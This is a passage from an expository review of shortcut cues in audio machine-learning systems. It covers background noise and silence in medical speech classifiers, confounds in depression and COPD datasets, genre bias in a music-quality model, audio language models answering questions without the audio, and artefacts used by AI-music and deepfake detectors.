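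A classifier that relied only on the noise in the Pitt recordings should not have worked elsewhere. Sun's main classifier may also have relied on the noise less than Liu's did. It used fixed features from a pretrained network, and in same-corpus tests it did no better on the original Pitt recordings than on the cleaned ones. If it had been using the cue that Liu and colleagues found, it should have done much better on the originals.

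The result still doesn't show that the classifier detected Alzheimer's disease. With 56 recordings, a score of 0.745 has a standard error of about 0.06. Age could also have raised the score. In Sun's figures for Pitt, people aged 75 or older made about 38% of the patients' recordings and 8% of the controls'. If the patients in the Lu corpus were also older, a classifier that detected older voices would have done well on both corpora.

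### Pauses as a symptom

People with dementia may pause more often or for longer, so some researchers deliberately give classifiers information about pauses. The timing of a silence can therefore be evidence of the illness, but the sound recorded during it usually reflects the recording conditions.

Liu and colleagues joined all the silences in a recording into one piece, which removed information about where each pause fell and how long it lasted. Their noise reduction did not change the total length of the silence, yet accuracy fell almost to chance. The 98.9% accuracy must therefore have come from the sound recorded during the silences.

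To test whether a diagnosis is being predicted from the pauses or from the sound of the room, a researcher could train two classifiers. One would receive only timing measurements, such as the number of pauses per minute, their average length and their share of the recording. The other would receive only the sound of the silences, joined together and cut to the same length for everyone. If only the first classifier predicted the diagnosis, the pauses would be a genuine cue, whereas if only the second did, the cue would be the sound of the room. Zhang and colleagues made a similar separation for fake speech by masking the sound of the pauses.

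A person has to mark the pauses by hand to time them, because software makes more mistakes in noisy recordings and its estimates of pause length would partly reflect the noise. Background noise can also distort pitch measurements by making software report half or double the true pitch.

*Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) combines three classifiers, one each for the sound of the recording, the words and the timing of the conversation. The weights that worked best on the development data were 0 for sound, 0.3 for words and 0.7 for timing, so the final system can't use room noise directly. The zero is weak evidence that the sound contains nothing useful, because the official development set has only 35 interviews.

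### Dysarthria

UA-Speech and TORGO are collections of speech from people with dysarthria, mostly due to cerebral palsy. Their creators wanted to improve speech recognition for such speakers, which can benefit from varied recording conditions. Other researchers then used the collections to test whether software could detect dysarthria. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi examined seven such detection methods in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases* (2022).

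They first estimated the signal-to-noise ratio, or how much louder the speech was than the noise. In UA-Speech, the average was 3.7 decibels for controls and −7.6 for people with dysarthria. In TORGO, it was 2.1 and −4.0. The gap may not come entirely from the room, since dysarthria can weaken the voice, which would also lower the ratio.

They then trained each method on the speech alone and on the rest of the recording alone. They left out one speaker at a time, trained on all the others, and classified the left-out speaker by majority vote over that speaker's recordings. The table gives the percentage of speakers classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

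| Method | UA-Speech, speech | UA-Speech, non-speech | TORGO, speech | TORGO, non-speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, large set of acoustic measures | 81.0 | 84.5 | 60.0 | 82.2 |
| Support vector machine, summary of the spectrum | 81.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 88.9 |
| Support vector machine, sparsity of the spectrum | 94.0 | 96.4 | 73.3 | 93.3 |
| Convolutional network | 95.2 | 97.6 | 53.3 | 77.8 |
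| Network that also learns to reconstruct its input | 98.8 | 100.0 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 95.2 | 97.6 | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0, unchanged | 54.8 | 58.3 | 55.6 | 57.8 |

Five methods did much better on TORGO without speech than with it. The sixth, fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, performed close to chance on TORGO, which Schu and colleagues attribute to the small amount of training data. Without fine-tuning, wav2vec 2.0 performed close to chance on both collections, so its results are no evidence that pretrained features detect the illness rather than the noise.

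Mislabeled speech can't explain the TORGO results. The software may have marked some slurred speech as non-speech, which would leave traces of the voices of people with dysarthria in the "silence", but the speech parts contained far more of the voice and gave lower scores. The classifier also can't have relied on recognizing individual speakers, because the speaker it was tested on was never in its training data. It must have used something that speakers in the same group shared.

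TORGO is too small to support precise figures. Schu and colleagues count seven speakers in each group, though their percentages fit a total of 15, where each speaker accounts for 6.7 percentage points. Jouaiti and Ma count seven speakers with dysarthria and eight without, while *Enhancing Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Severity Classification with DSSCNet and Cross-Corpus Adaptation* (2025) gives eight with and seven without. Researchers still use both collections. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2025) notes that models trained on such data tend to learn about the environment, and that only a few small studies have tried to make them robust to it.

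### Five collections, one test

Jouaiti and Ma used the same procedure on all five of their collections to find out how common the problem is. They trained a standard classifier (gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees) on the first second of each recording, on the non-speech parts, or on the whole recording. They did this with and without noise reduction, and with three sets of features. About 80% of the speakers were in the training set and 20% in the test set.

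They conclude that classifiers often did as well on silence as on whole recordings "across all datasets". The classifiers predicted only the recording site in UCLASS, so that dataset provides no evidence about diagnosis. For the other four datasets, the table gives the range of weighted F1 scores over the three feature sets. The approximate number of test speakers and the score for guessing are calculated from the group sizes.

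| Collection | Test speakers | Score without listening | Whole recordings | Non-speech | Non-speech after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO (dysarthria) | 3 | about 0.50 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Neurovoz (Parkinson's) | 22 | about 0.50 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.48–0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL (Parkinson's) | 7 | about 0.50 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.54–0.87 |
| Extended DAIC (depression) | 55 | about 0.66 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.60–0.72 |

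The TORGO result supports the conclusion, but mostly because Schu and colleagues had already found the same thing with a better design. The TORGO test had only three speakers, so coin tosses would classify at least two of them correctly half the time.

The results on MDVR-KCL contradict it. On the original recordings, the classifier lost most of its advantage when it was given only the non-speech parts, as expected if it had been using the voice. After noise reduction, one set of features scored 0.87 on non-speech, but the other two scored 0.60 and 0.54. The test included only about seven people, so the 0.87 is probably due to chance.

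The depression data neither support nor contradict it. Of the 275 participants, 209 (76%) were not depressed. A program that always answered "not depressed" would have an F1 score of about 0.86 for that group and 0 for the other, so its weighted F1 would be

0.76 × 0.86 + 0.24 × 0 ≈ 0.66.

The classifiers scored between 0.66 and 0.75 on whole recordings, which is hardly better. Similar scores on silence therefore don't show that silence reveals the diagnosis, because the classifiers had barely learned to recognise depression. The scores for the first second and the whole interview were also identical to two decimals for all three feature sets. This suggests that the classifiers' output depended little on the audio, or that something went wrong in the processing.

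Neurovoz's creators report that they recorded everyone in the same conditions with the same equipment. But the classifiers scored almost as well on the non-speech parts as on whole recordings, and noise reduction lowered the score. Either the conditions were less uniform than reported, or the non-speech parts still contained some signs of the illness.

The second explanation is plausible because of how Jouaiti and Ma found the silence. Their software estimates the probability that someone is speaking at each moment, and they initially counted a moment as speech only if the probability was at least 0.8. The ADReSSo researchers used the default of 0.5. A higher threshold puts more faint and breathy sounds in the non-speech part, and Parkinson's disease tends to make speech quieter. Noise reduction may remove these sounds along with the hum, so the drop in the score is consistent with both explanations.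 Repeating the test with hand-marked silences could distinguish them.

Jouaiti and Ma also argue that the first second of a recording should contain too little speech for a diagnosis. This argument is convincing for TORGO, where most recordings begin with silence, but not for Neurovoz, where only 10% do.

They acknowledge that their study does not identify the cues or show that all of the performance comes from them. Their classifier was deliberately simple, and its scores on whole recordings were often lower than published ones. A stronger classifier might get more from the speech.

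### The interviewer's questions

The interviewer's words in depression interviews contain a cue that a silence test cannot find. DAIC-WOZ is a collection of 189 interviews, which Extended DAIC enlarges. An animated character named Ellie asks the questions, which a person in another room chooses from a list of 191 prompts. *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), a paper by Burdisso and colleagues, first reported that these prompts predict whether the participant is depressed.

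Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, also ran the test on Extended DAIC and on ANDROIDS, a collection of interviews with 116 Italians. They used only transcripts, so room noise could not directly affect the result. They trained two kinds of language classifier, each once on the participant's words alone and once on the interviewer's. On ANDROIDS, the first kind had a macro-F1 of 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participant's. The second kind scored 0.97 and 0.93, respectively.

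The interviewer's questions depend on the participant's answers. In the English interviews, the classifiers concentrated on prompts such as "Do you still go to therapy now?", and the interviewer's next question was different for people who said no. As with Clever Hans, the questioner reveals the answer. Such a classifier would be little use for screening, which aims to find people who are not yet in treatment.

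The English interviews give weaker evidence than ANDROIDS. The best interviewer-only classifier scored 0.88 on the development part of DAIC-WOZ but 0.62 on the test part with the same settings, where the equivalent participant-only classifier scored 0.59. The other type of classifier did better with the participant's words on the DAIC-WOZ test part (0.68 against 0.53) and with the interviewer's on Extended DAIC (0.56 against 0.40). The researchers chose the settings that worked best on the development data, which probably inflated the development scores. ANDROIDS has no separate test set, so its scores may also be too high, but 0.98 is too far above guessing for that to be the whole explanation.

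### Matching for age in a test for lung disease

Removing speech reveals differences between recordings, but researchers need matching to find differences between the people in them, as in the UK study of COVID-19. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (Kafentzis and Arvaniti, 2026) used matching on a Swedish collection for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease that is much more common in older people. The participants had recorded themselves saying a sustained "ah" on their own smartphones.

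The collection's creators had described the patients and controls as matched for age to within five years, with average ages of 72.04 and 72.13. Kafentzis and Arvaniti found that the balance disappears when each person counts once. One 80-year-old control had made 306 of the 1,246 recordings, which raised the average age per recording. After excluding this person, they had 30 patients with an average age of 72.7 and 37 controls with an average of 64.7. They expressed the gap as a standardised mean difference, which divides the difference in means by the typical spread within the groups:

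(72.73 − 64.68) / √((6.34² + 14.37²) / 2) ≈ 0.73.

Researchers conventionally treat anything above 0.1 as an imbalance. Scoring people only by how close their age was to 78, without any sound, would give an AUC of 0.721. Classifiers that used voice, age or both had AUCs between 0.671 and 0.741, with no statistically significant differences between them. The ordinary test therefore couldn't show whether a classifier was using the voice.

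Kafentzis and Arvaniti then drew 2,000 test groups of about 24 pairs each, matching every patient with a control no more than two years older or younger. They checked that age alone no longer predicted the disease in these groups (AUC 0.510).

| What the classifier used | AUC, all 67 people | AUC, matched for age | 95% interval, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.709 | 0.531 | 0.423–0.649 |
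| Age, gender and 49 voice measures | 0.712 | 0.626 | 0.474–0.778 |
| The 49 voice measures only | 0.696 | 0.717 | 0.552–0.859 |

The classifier that used only the voice scored the same after matching. Adding age to the training data seems to have made the matched result worse, because the classifier relied on age, which matching made useless, and learned less from the voice. A researcher who trains with age and later removes it may therefore underestimate how much the voice contributes.

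The voice result is encouraging but uncertain. On the matched groups, a second type of decision-tree classifier also had an AUC of 0.717, but a simpler linear classifier had only 0.583, which was not significantly better than guessing. Of the 12 feature sets tested, only the 49 voice measures did significantly better than age in the matched groups, and the researchers did not correct for making 12 comparisons.

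Matching by age does not control for recording conditions either. Patients and controls may have used different phones or recorded in different rooms, and Kafentzis and Arvaniti consider this the main alternative explanation for the remaining signal. They could not run a silence test because they had only numerical measurements of the vowels, without the audio or any details of the phones.

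## Do models that rate music or answer questions about it use the sound?

Listeners' opinions are the only standard for checking a program that rates songs, whereas a doctor can check whether a voice test diagnosed Parkinson's disease correctly.

### Scoring the quality of a song

SongEval is a neural network trained on songs that people rated to score the aesthetic quality of songs. Developers of music generators use such scores to choose training data, to compare generators, and as a reward for training generators to make higher-scoring songs. If the scores depended on genre, this would push generators towards the favoured genres.

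*Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) reported a strong link between genre and rating in SongEval's training data. Of the 2,399 songs, 1,131 were pop, with an average rating of 3.50. The 262 classical pieces averaged 2.73 and the 67 jazz pieces 2.44. Not every rare genre was rated low, since the 106 country songs averaged 3.43. Rating datasets often consist of AI-generated songs, so the low jazz ratings may have been fair if the generators were bad at jazz. Even so, a model that learned from them to rate jazz low would be wrong about good jazz recordings.

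To see whether the model had learned this, the researchers ran it on real recordings, using 50 tracks from each of ten genres in MTG-Jamendo and 100 from each of ten genres in a collection called M6. On MTG-Jamendo, pop had an average score of about 3.5 and jazz less than 2.5, and the gaps on M6 were similar. They also trained a small classifier to tell pop from other music and compared its output with SongEval's scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, was 0.81 on MTG-Jamendo and 0.88 on M6.

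These tests show that the scores follow genre, but not that they are wrong. Equal numbers of tracks don't guarantee equal quality, and the researchers had no human ratings for these recordings. They therefore used CMI, a collection of song pairs, each with a preferred song. One part has preferences from people, and the other has "pseudo-labels", which are not direct human judgements. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which SongEval scored the preferred song higher, before and after the researchers' proposed correction.

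| Pairs | Human preferences, original | Human preferences, corrected | Pseudo-labels, original | Pseudo-labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.7 | 71.5 | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| Same genre | 66.9 | 70.3 | 56.3 | 57.9 |
| Different genres | 71.3 | 73.5 | 52.7 | 54.5 |

When both songs came from the same genre, SongEval's agreement with listeners ranged from about 64% to 66% for classical, jazz and pop to 74.6% for hip hop. Guessing would score 50%. Agreement was higher when the songs came from different genres, whereas one would expect the opposite if genre bias were SongEval's main problem. This is probably because listeners often chose pop too, so a bias towards pop lowered agreement only slightly.

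Ordinary training minimises the average of *e*, the squared error on each song. The correction minimises the average of *e*³ instead. A song with twice the squared error then counts eight times as much, so the network cannot do well by fitting only the easy, typical songs. The correction also adds a term that penalises differences between genres in the average error.

The correction improved agreement by two to three points on the human preferences, and the correlation with pop-likeness fell to 0.62 on MTG-Jamendo and 0.68 on M6. The results for particular pairs of genres are more mixed. The table shows how often the first genre won, in percent.

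| Pair | People | SongEval | SongEval, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop against rock | 64.5 | 77.4 | 80.6 |
| Pop against hip hop | 83.2 | 82.4 | 79.8 |
| Pop against jazz | 46.2 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| Pop against classical | 67.5 | 80.7 | 84.3 |
| Jazz against classical | 60.0 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

The bias towards pop disappeared in comparisons with jazz but grew in comparisons with rock and classical. The jazz result is also doubtful. If SongEval chose pop 15 percentage points more often than people did, the two must have disagreed on at least 15% of the pairs, but the researchers report 87.9% agreement, which leaves only 12.1% disagreement. The percentages may come from different, and perhaps very small, sets of pairs.

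The method could achieve little more than a partial improvement. It evens out how closely the network fits the ratings in each genre but doesn't change the ratings, so a network that fitted them perfectly would still give jazz a low average. Zhang and colleagues say that a more diverse and balanced set of ratings remains essential, and that the model may use other cues, such as loudness or instrumentation.

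How much genre should matter is also unclear. In *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025) point out that "quality" is hard to define and that inexperienced listeners may confuse a piece's artistic quality with its recording quality. A model trained on such listeners' ratings would learn the same confusion.

### Answering questions without the recording

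Zhang and colleagues got the genre labels for CMI from Qwen3-Omni, an audio language model. Such a model combines a language model with a network that converts sound into a form the language model can process, so people can ask it questions about a recording. Researchers usually test these models with multiple-choice questions. A simple control is to ask the same questions with the recording removed or replaced by noise. If the score hardly changes, the test does not show that the model used the sound.

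*MuChoMusic* (Weck, Manco and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,187 questions about 644 music tracks. A language model wrote the questions from people's descriptions of the tracks, and 222 people checked them against the recordings. In August 2024, the best of five audio language models answered 51.4% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers replaced each recording with white noise or a random track, only two of the five models did significantly worse.

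In *Are you really listening?* (April 2025), Zang, O'Brien and colleagues gave the questions to 11 language models that cannot process sound, telling them to guess if necessary. Eight scored above 50%, and the best scored 56.4%. OpenMU, an audio language model, scored lower than the text-only model it is based on.

The wording of the options explains much of this. Each MuChoMusic question has one correct answer, one wrong answer of the right kind, one statement that is true of the recording but does not answer the question, and one that is neither true nor relevant. One question asks which genre best describes the music:

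- Acoustic folk
- Techno
- Features acoustic guitars
- Indie folk

"Features acoustic guitars" is not a genre, so it can't be the answer, but it suggests that the recording contains guitars. That makes techno unlikely and leaves two kinds of folk, raising the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50%. Ten of the 11 text-only models chose indie folk, the correct answer. General knowledge helps with other questions. For example, a piece is more likely to open with an acoustic guitar than with a "rueful tune".

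Zang and colleagues then kept the questions and correct answers but wrote new wrong options. They measured how much a question depends on the sound with a "perceptual index",

PI = (probability of all wrong options) / (probability of all options),

where the probabilities come from a small text-only model. They had another language model generate many plausible wrong answers and kept those to which the small model gave the highest probability. The average index rose from 0.427 to 0.861. Text-only models then scored close to guessing, and audio language models scored near or below it when they received noise.

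However, the new options work against general knowledge as well as removing its advantage. An index of 0.861 means that the small model gave the correct answer an average probability of about 14%, which is below chance. The rewriting also could not fix bad questions. Two have "Not specified in the description" as the correct answer, although the model being tested never sees a description.

A larger test in April 2026 had similar results for more recent models. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, ran eight audio language models on three benchmarks with and without the recordings. They left the sound out instead of replacing it with silence, because silence can itself disturb a model's answers. One question, about the source of a "moo" sound, can be answered without the recording. The table gives the average accuracy in percent. The last column, calculated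 from the others, is the share of the advantage over guessing that remained without sound.

| Benchmark | With sound | Without sound | Guessing | Advantage kept without sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 45 |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 29 |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 25.9 | 42 |

Foo and colleagues conclude that models keep 60% to 72% of their score without sound. That figure includes points a model could get by guessing, so the last column is a fairer measure. The recordings added 14 to 24 points, so the models did use them, but the scores substantially overstate how much the models learned from the recordings. The problem varied widely between models. On MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 75.0% with sound and 60.9% without, while DeSTA-2.5 fell from 65.2% to 28.1%, close to the score from guessing.

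The music questions in MMAU depended on sound less than those about speech or everyday noises. Average accuracy on the music questions was 65.9% with the whole clip, 64.6% with half of it and 47.1% with no audio.

Foo and colleagues also report that about 96% of the questions that required sound needed only a fragment of the clip. This figure is probably too high, because they counted a question as needing only a fragment if the model answered it correctly from any one of several fragments. Five independent guesses at a question with four options would include a correct one 76% of the time.

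MMAU was still the most widely adopted benchmark in August 2026, according to *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026). Newer tests are designed to require listening. *Music I Care About* (Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič, 2026) generates questions from a written score, such as what the fourth soprano note is, and takes the wrong options from the same piece where possible. When the researchers removed the music or replaced it with noise for two Gemini models in July 2026, accuracy dropped clearly but stayed above the 20% expected from guessing, perhaps because some answers are more common than others in chorales. The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.0%, but the researchers did not report this control for it, and its score combines questions about recordings, sheet music and text notation. In October 2026, *MUB* (2026) introduced questions that hide the identity of the recording, which should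 make it harder to answer from knowledge of a famous song.

### Traces left by music generators

AI-generated music made up more than half of new uploads to the streaming service Deezer in July 2026, according to a company announcement cited in *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026). Early detectors of AI-generated music seemed almost perfect.

In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) tried to avoid building a horse system. They noted that a detector could rely on genre or file format if the real and generated music differed in either. They therefore passed 25,000 real tracks through autoencoders, networks that compress sound and then rebuild it. Music generators use the rebuilding half, the decoder, to turn their output into audio. The researchers saved each rebuilt track at the original's bit rate, so that the decoder's traces would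 be the only difference.

In January 2025, their best network labelled 99.8% of the test recordings correctly. They then altered the recordings without retraining the network. The table gives the percentage labelled correctly. For Encodec and DAC, two widely used decoders, it gives the range across three settings of each.

| Alteration | All recordings | Rebuilt by Encodec | Rebuilt by DAC | Real |
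|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 99.7–100 | 99.3–99.7 | 99.7 |
| Tempo, up to 20% | 88.6 | 72.5–76.4 | 79.1–84.4 | 99.4 |
| Pitch, up to two semitones | 66.6 | 1.1–1.2 | 1.7–3.1 | 99.4 |
| White noise | 66.6 | 23.0–34.9 | 50.3–58.0 | 99.9 |
| MP3 compression | 73.8 | 7.0–57.0 | 44.3–69.7 | 99.3 |
| AAC compression | 58.4 | 0.8–12.7 | 2.9–7.5 | 99.7 |

Almost all the errors were generated recordings classified as real, apparently because the network relied on traces it knew and defaulted to "real" when it found none. A network trained on one family of decoders also usually missed recordings from another. Further training on the altered recordings restored high accuracy, but the researchers stress that training data will always lack some alteration or generator.

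Later in 2025, Afchar and three co-authors explained where the traces come from in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025). A decoder has to turn a short sequence of numbers into a long one. A common method inserts zeros between the values and then smooths the result with a short filter. Inserting zeros repeats the sequence's spectrum at higher frequencies, including the strong peak that it usually has at 0 Hz. If the original sequence has *f* values per second and the decoder makes it *k* times longer, peaks appear at

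0, *f*, 2*f*, … up to ⌊*k*/2⌋ × *f*.

For example, 1,000 values per second and *k* = 8 would give five peaks, at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 Hz. The filter is too short to remove them all, and later layers copy them again. The peaks' positions depend on the decoder's design, not its training data. A simple classifier that looked only for such peaks was over 99% accurate in several tests, including some with music from the commercial generators Suno and Udio.

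This also explains why changing the pitch or speed defeats the detectors, since it moves the peaks. Sturm co-authored *The AI music arms race* (2025), which assembled 10,000 human-made and 20,000 generated tracks and helped show that the weakness was widespread. According to a later summary in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), all the systems tested in the 2025 study, including a commercial one, failed after simple alterations. Resampling the audio to 22,050 samples a second alone changed the label of many generated tracks.

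Dugelay and colleagues, who include two of the Deezer researchers, built a detector that tolerates changes of speed. Speeding up a recording multiplies every frequency by the same factor, which moves every peak by the same distance on a logarithmic scale. The detector slides a learned pattern along this scale and uses the best match. In July 2026, they tested it on tracks from Suno v5 at 0.7 to 1.4 times the original speed. After training on recordings with altered speeds, it had an F1 score of 0.986, compared with 0.675 for their version of the earlier peak detector with the same training. It did worse on tracks with altered pitch. It still usually ranked generated tracks above real ones (AUC 0.963), but most generated tracks fell below its threshold, so its F1 score was only 0.279. It also needs retraining for each new generator.

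The real tracks in this experiment came from FMA and the generated ones from Suno, the kind of mismatch that Afchar and colleagues had tried to avoid. But the detector also estimated how much each generated track had been sped up or slowed down, with an average error of only 0.0004. This suggests that it was relying on a fixed pattern in the generated audio rather than a general difference in style.

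### Whether the traces are irrelevant

Afchar and colleagues wanted a detector that recognises an artificial decoder whatever the music. The peaks are the right evidence for that task because they come from the generator's design, not from how someone collected the recordings. Rubio and colleagues similarly count traces of synthesis as legitimate cues for fake speech.

The objection is that most people want to know who made the music. Every "fake" track in the January 2025 training data was a human recording passed through a decoder. A detector trained this way would probably flag a human song compressed with the same software, and it would miss an AI composition performed by musicians. *Beyond Artifacts* (2026) instead looks for features of the music itself, with the aim of recognising songs from new generators.

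Ordinary editing can also leave artefacts in human music, so *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) treats edited recordings as a difficult test for detectors. Editing caused few false alarms in the 2025 experiment, where the network still labelled at least 99.3% of the altered real recordings correctly. A false alarm could still harm a musician's income and reputation, and Dugelay and colleagues recommend that a person review each case.

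Music that people and AI make together is harder to classify under either view. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) tested detectors on human compositions that AI models had modified. Three networks that analyse spectrograms missed 0%, 1.7% and 4.8% of these tracks, and other detectors missed more. These figures mean little without the detectors' false alarm rates on purely human music.

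## Which cues should a system be kept from using, and what works?

Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on what people want from the system, which is why Sturm judges a horse by its use case. One example is the network that labelled ballroom dances by tempo. Dixon and colleagues wrote in 2004 that tempo is among the most important features for telling dance genres apart, and it is a good cue for sorting tracks for a dance class. Sturm replies that researchers usually treat tempo and rhythm separately. Dixon's own features for rhythmic patterns don't change with tempo, and other researchers have compared rhythms independently of it. A program that measures tempo is of little use to someone who wants to find or compose music with the rhythmic pattern of a samba.

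The same goes for artist identity. A program that fills in missing genre tags in a music service's fixed catalogue could do well by recognising the singer, because most artists stay within a genre. It would be no help with a debut album, and its score would not show that it had learned what makes a song blues. The inaudible sound in GTZAN is a more extreme case. It might help a program tag further excerpts copied from the same sources, but Sturm and Flexer consider it irrelevant for human listeners.

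A cue is safe to use if it still predicts the label wherever people use the system, and if nobody takes the score as evidence of some other ability. Tempo predicts the label in competition dancing, but it isn't safe to use when the stated task is rhythm, because people then take the score as evidence that the system recognizes rhythm.

### The case for and against silence

It is harder to decide whether a system should be kept from using silence to detect fake speech. Missing silence is partly a real flaw in the synthesis, because a synthesiser that leaves out breaths and pauses produces bad speech. But it also partly results from how developers trimmed their training recordings and how someone later cut the clips.

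*The Sound of Silence* (2022) gives the best argument for keeping silence as a cue. It tested a small classifier, built from the first digits of the numbers that describe a recording's spectrum, on speech from several kinds of synthesiser. Most of the classifier's accuracy came from the silent parts, because synthesisers handle speech well but fail to generate silence with realistic statistics. Removing the silence discards evidence of this failure and makes some attacks very hard to detect, as the results on Tacotron 2 showed. Keeping it also means developers don't have to choose a threshold for removing it.

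The argument against is that the cue can reverse, as it does between ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild. Suppose the voice in a recording makes it three times as likely to be genuine as fake, and that a short opening silence is four times as common among fakes in the training data. A detector that combines the two as independent evidence gets odds of

3 × 1/4 = 0.75,

and calls the recording fake. In a collection where short silences are four times as common among genuine recordings, the correct odds are 3 × 4 = 12 to 1 in favour of genuine. The detector has turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and the person who suffers may be someone whose real recording a news editor cut tightly.

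Elabid and Arar cite a measurement by Xiao and colleagues that fits this. Xiao's group compared the internal activity of two pretrained speech models on fake and genuine speech, and measured how much of the difference lies along the directions that separate silence from speech. After adjustment for the number of directions, the share was 13–14% on ASVspoof 2019 and 0.3–0.5% on In-the-Wild.

An attacker can also add or cut a pause in seconds, so the length of the silence at the start and end of a clip is a poor cue, even where it works. The sound inside a pause is better evidence, as Müller and colleagues argued, because it is harder to fake. But compression and noise reduction can damage it, and a detector that relies on it alone would fail on a clip without pauses.

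### Training on real recordings only

The silence problem also affects fake videos. Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, found that the fake videos in FakeAVCeleb and AV-DeepFake1M, two of the most widely used collections of fake videos with sound, start with a very brief silence. This silence alone separated real from fake with AUCs of 98.4% and 98.2%, respectively. Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025), in *DeepFake Doctor*, found the silence in every type of FakeAVCeleb fake that has synthetic speech, so it probably came from the speech software.

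Smeu and colleagues responded by training their detector, AVH-Align, only on real videos. It builds on AV-HuBERT, a network pretrained on speech and the matching lip movements. The detector learns how sound and picture go together from moment to moment, and it treats a poor match as a sign of a fake. Since the training data contain no fakes, neither silence nor any other cue that distinguishes the two classes can predict the label there, even if nobody has noticed the cue.

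To measure how much performance is lost by training on real videos alone, the researchers also trained a version on labelled real and fake videos. On the official test set, this supervised version had an AUC of 99.90%, compared with 85.24% for the version trained only on real videos. When the researchers trimmed the silence from the test videos, the supervised version fell from 100.0% to 83.1% and the other from 85.9% to 83.5%. Trimming the silence therefore removed the supervised version's entire advantage of about 14 points.

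The remedy has a drawback that these figures don't show, because a detector of mismatches relies on only one kind of evidence. Klemt and colleagues tested AVAD, an older detector that also learned from real videos alone. On DeepSpeak v1, a newer collection, AVAD was competitive only when the audio was fake. On videos made with one lip-synthesis method, which kept the real audio, it did much worse than on FakeAVCeleb. They suspect that DeepSpeak's videos differ more from the ones AVAD learned from. A detector trained only on real videos may therefore mistake an unfamiliar kind of real video for a fake, or the reverse.

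*Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) describes a detector trained on fakes that the researchers made themselves, with subtle mismatches between sound and picture. They report that it did better than AVH-Align under every type and level of disturbance they tried. Training on these fakes is a compromise because it brings labels back. A quirk in how the fakes are made could become a new cue, but the researchers control the process and can look for such quirks.

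### Random starting points and trimmed training data

Klemt and colleagues kept the fakes in the training data. Their detector, SIMBA, receives 16 video frames and the matching sound. If every clip starts at the beginning of the video, the silence is always in the same place, so they started each training clip at a random point, which usually left the silence out.

Klemt and colleagues trained SIMBA on all but one kind of manipulation in FakeAVCeleb and tested it on the kind they left out. Some versions learned only to tell real from fake, while others learned to name the manipulation. Some received consecutive frames, and others received every fifth frame, which covers a longer stretch of the video. The table gives the average AUC in percent over four kinds of manipulation. The trimmed scores are calculated from the differences they report.

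| Version of SIMBA | Fixed start, whole videos | Fixed start, silence trimmed | Random start, whole videos | Random start, silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or fake, consecutive frames | 90.4 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 86.4 |
| Kind of manipulation, consecutive frames | 95.2 | 79.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Real or fake, every fifth frame | 95.2 | 82.6 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| Kind of manipulation, every fifth frame | 94.4 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 95.0 |

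Random starts lowered the score on whole videos by up to 5.7 points, but those points had come from the silence. On trimmed videos, every version did better with random starts. The largest change was for real videos with fake audio. Without random starts, the second version in the table scored 99.98% on whole videos and about 54%, close to guessing, on trimmed ones. With random starts, it scored 93.9% and 92.6%.

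The researchers also found the cue in DeepSpeak v1, where it was easier to miss. The lengths of the opening silence looked balanced between real and fake videos, except that two lip-synthesis methods were overrepresented among the shortest. The two versions with fixed starts still lost 4 to 9 points on those methods after trimming, and random starts removed almost all of this loss.

For speech without video, Elabid and Arar trained on trimmed audio and measured the effect separately for each layer of WavLM. With layer 6, the EER on untrimmed ASVspoof 2019 recordings rose by 2.1 points, from 2.4% to about 4.5%, but on untrimmed In-the-Wild recordings it fell by 3.9 points. With layer 12, it rose by 5.9 points on ASVspoof 2019 and hardly changed on In-the-Wild. Trimming the training data can therefore raise the error on one collection without lowering it on another. A developer who tested only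 on the 2019 data would see the error rise with both layers and miss the improvement on In-the-Wild with layer 6.

Their results for long recordings help explain the gain. The classifier receives at most the central four seconds, so its input from a longer recording includes little or none of the silence at the ends. On In-the-Wild recordings longer than four seconds, training on trimmed audio still lowered the EER for layer 4 from 16.65% to 12.81%. The classifier probably learned more about the speech when it could not rely on silence during training. Ignoring misleading silence in the test recordings can't explain the improvement, because the four-second window mostly excludes that silence.

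Trimming can create a new problem because many systems add zeros to short recordings to bring them to a fixed length, and trimmed recordings need more of them. Elabid and Arar found that in WavLM these zeros change the representation of the speech itself, by an average of 31% at layer 4 for untrimmed recordings and 44% for trimmed ones. They avoided the problem by processing each recording at its own length.

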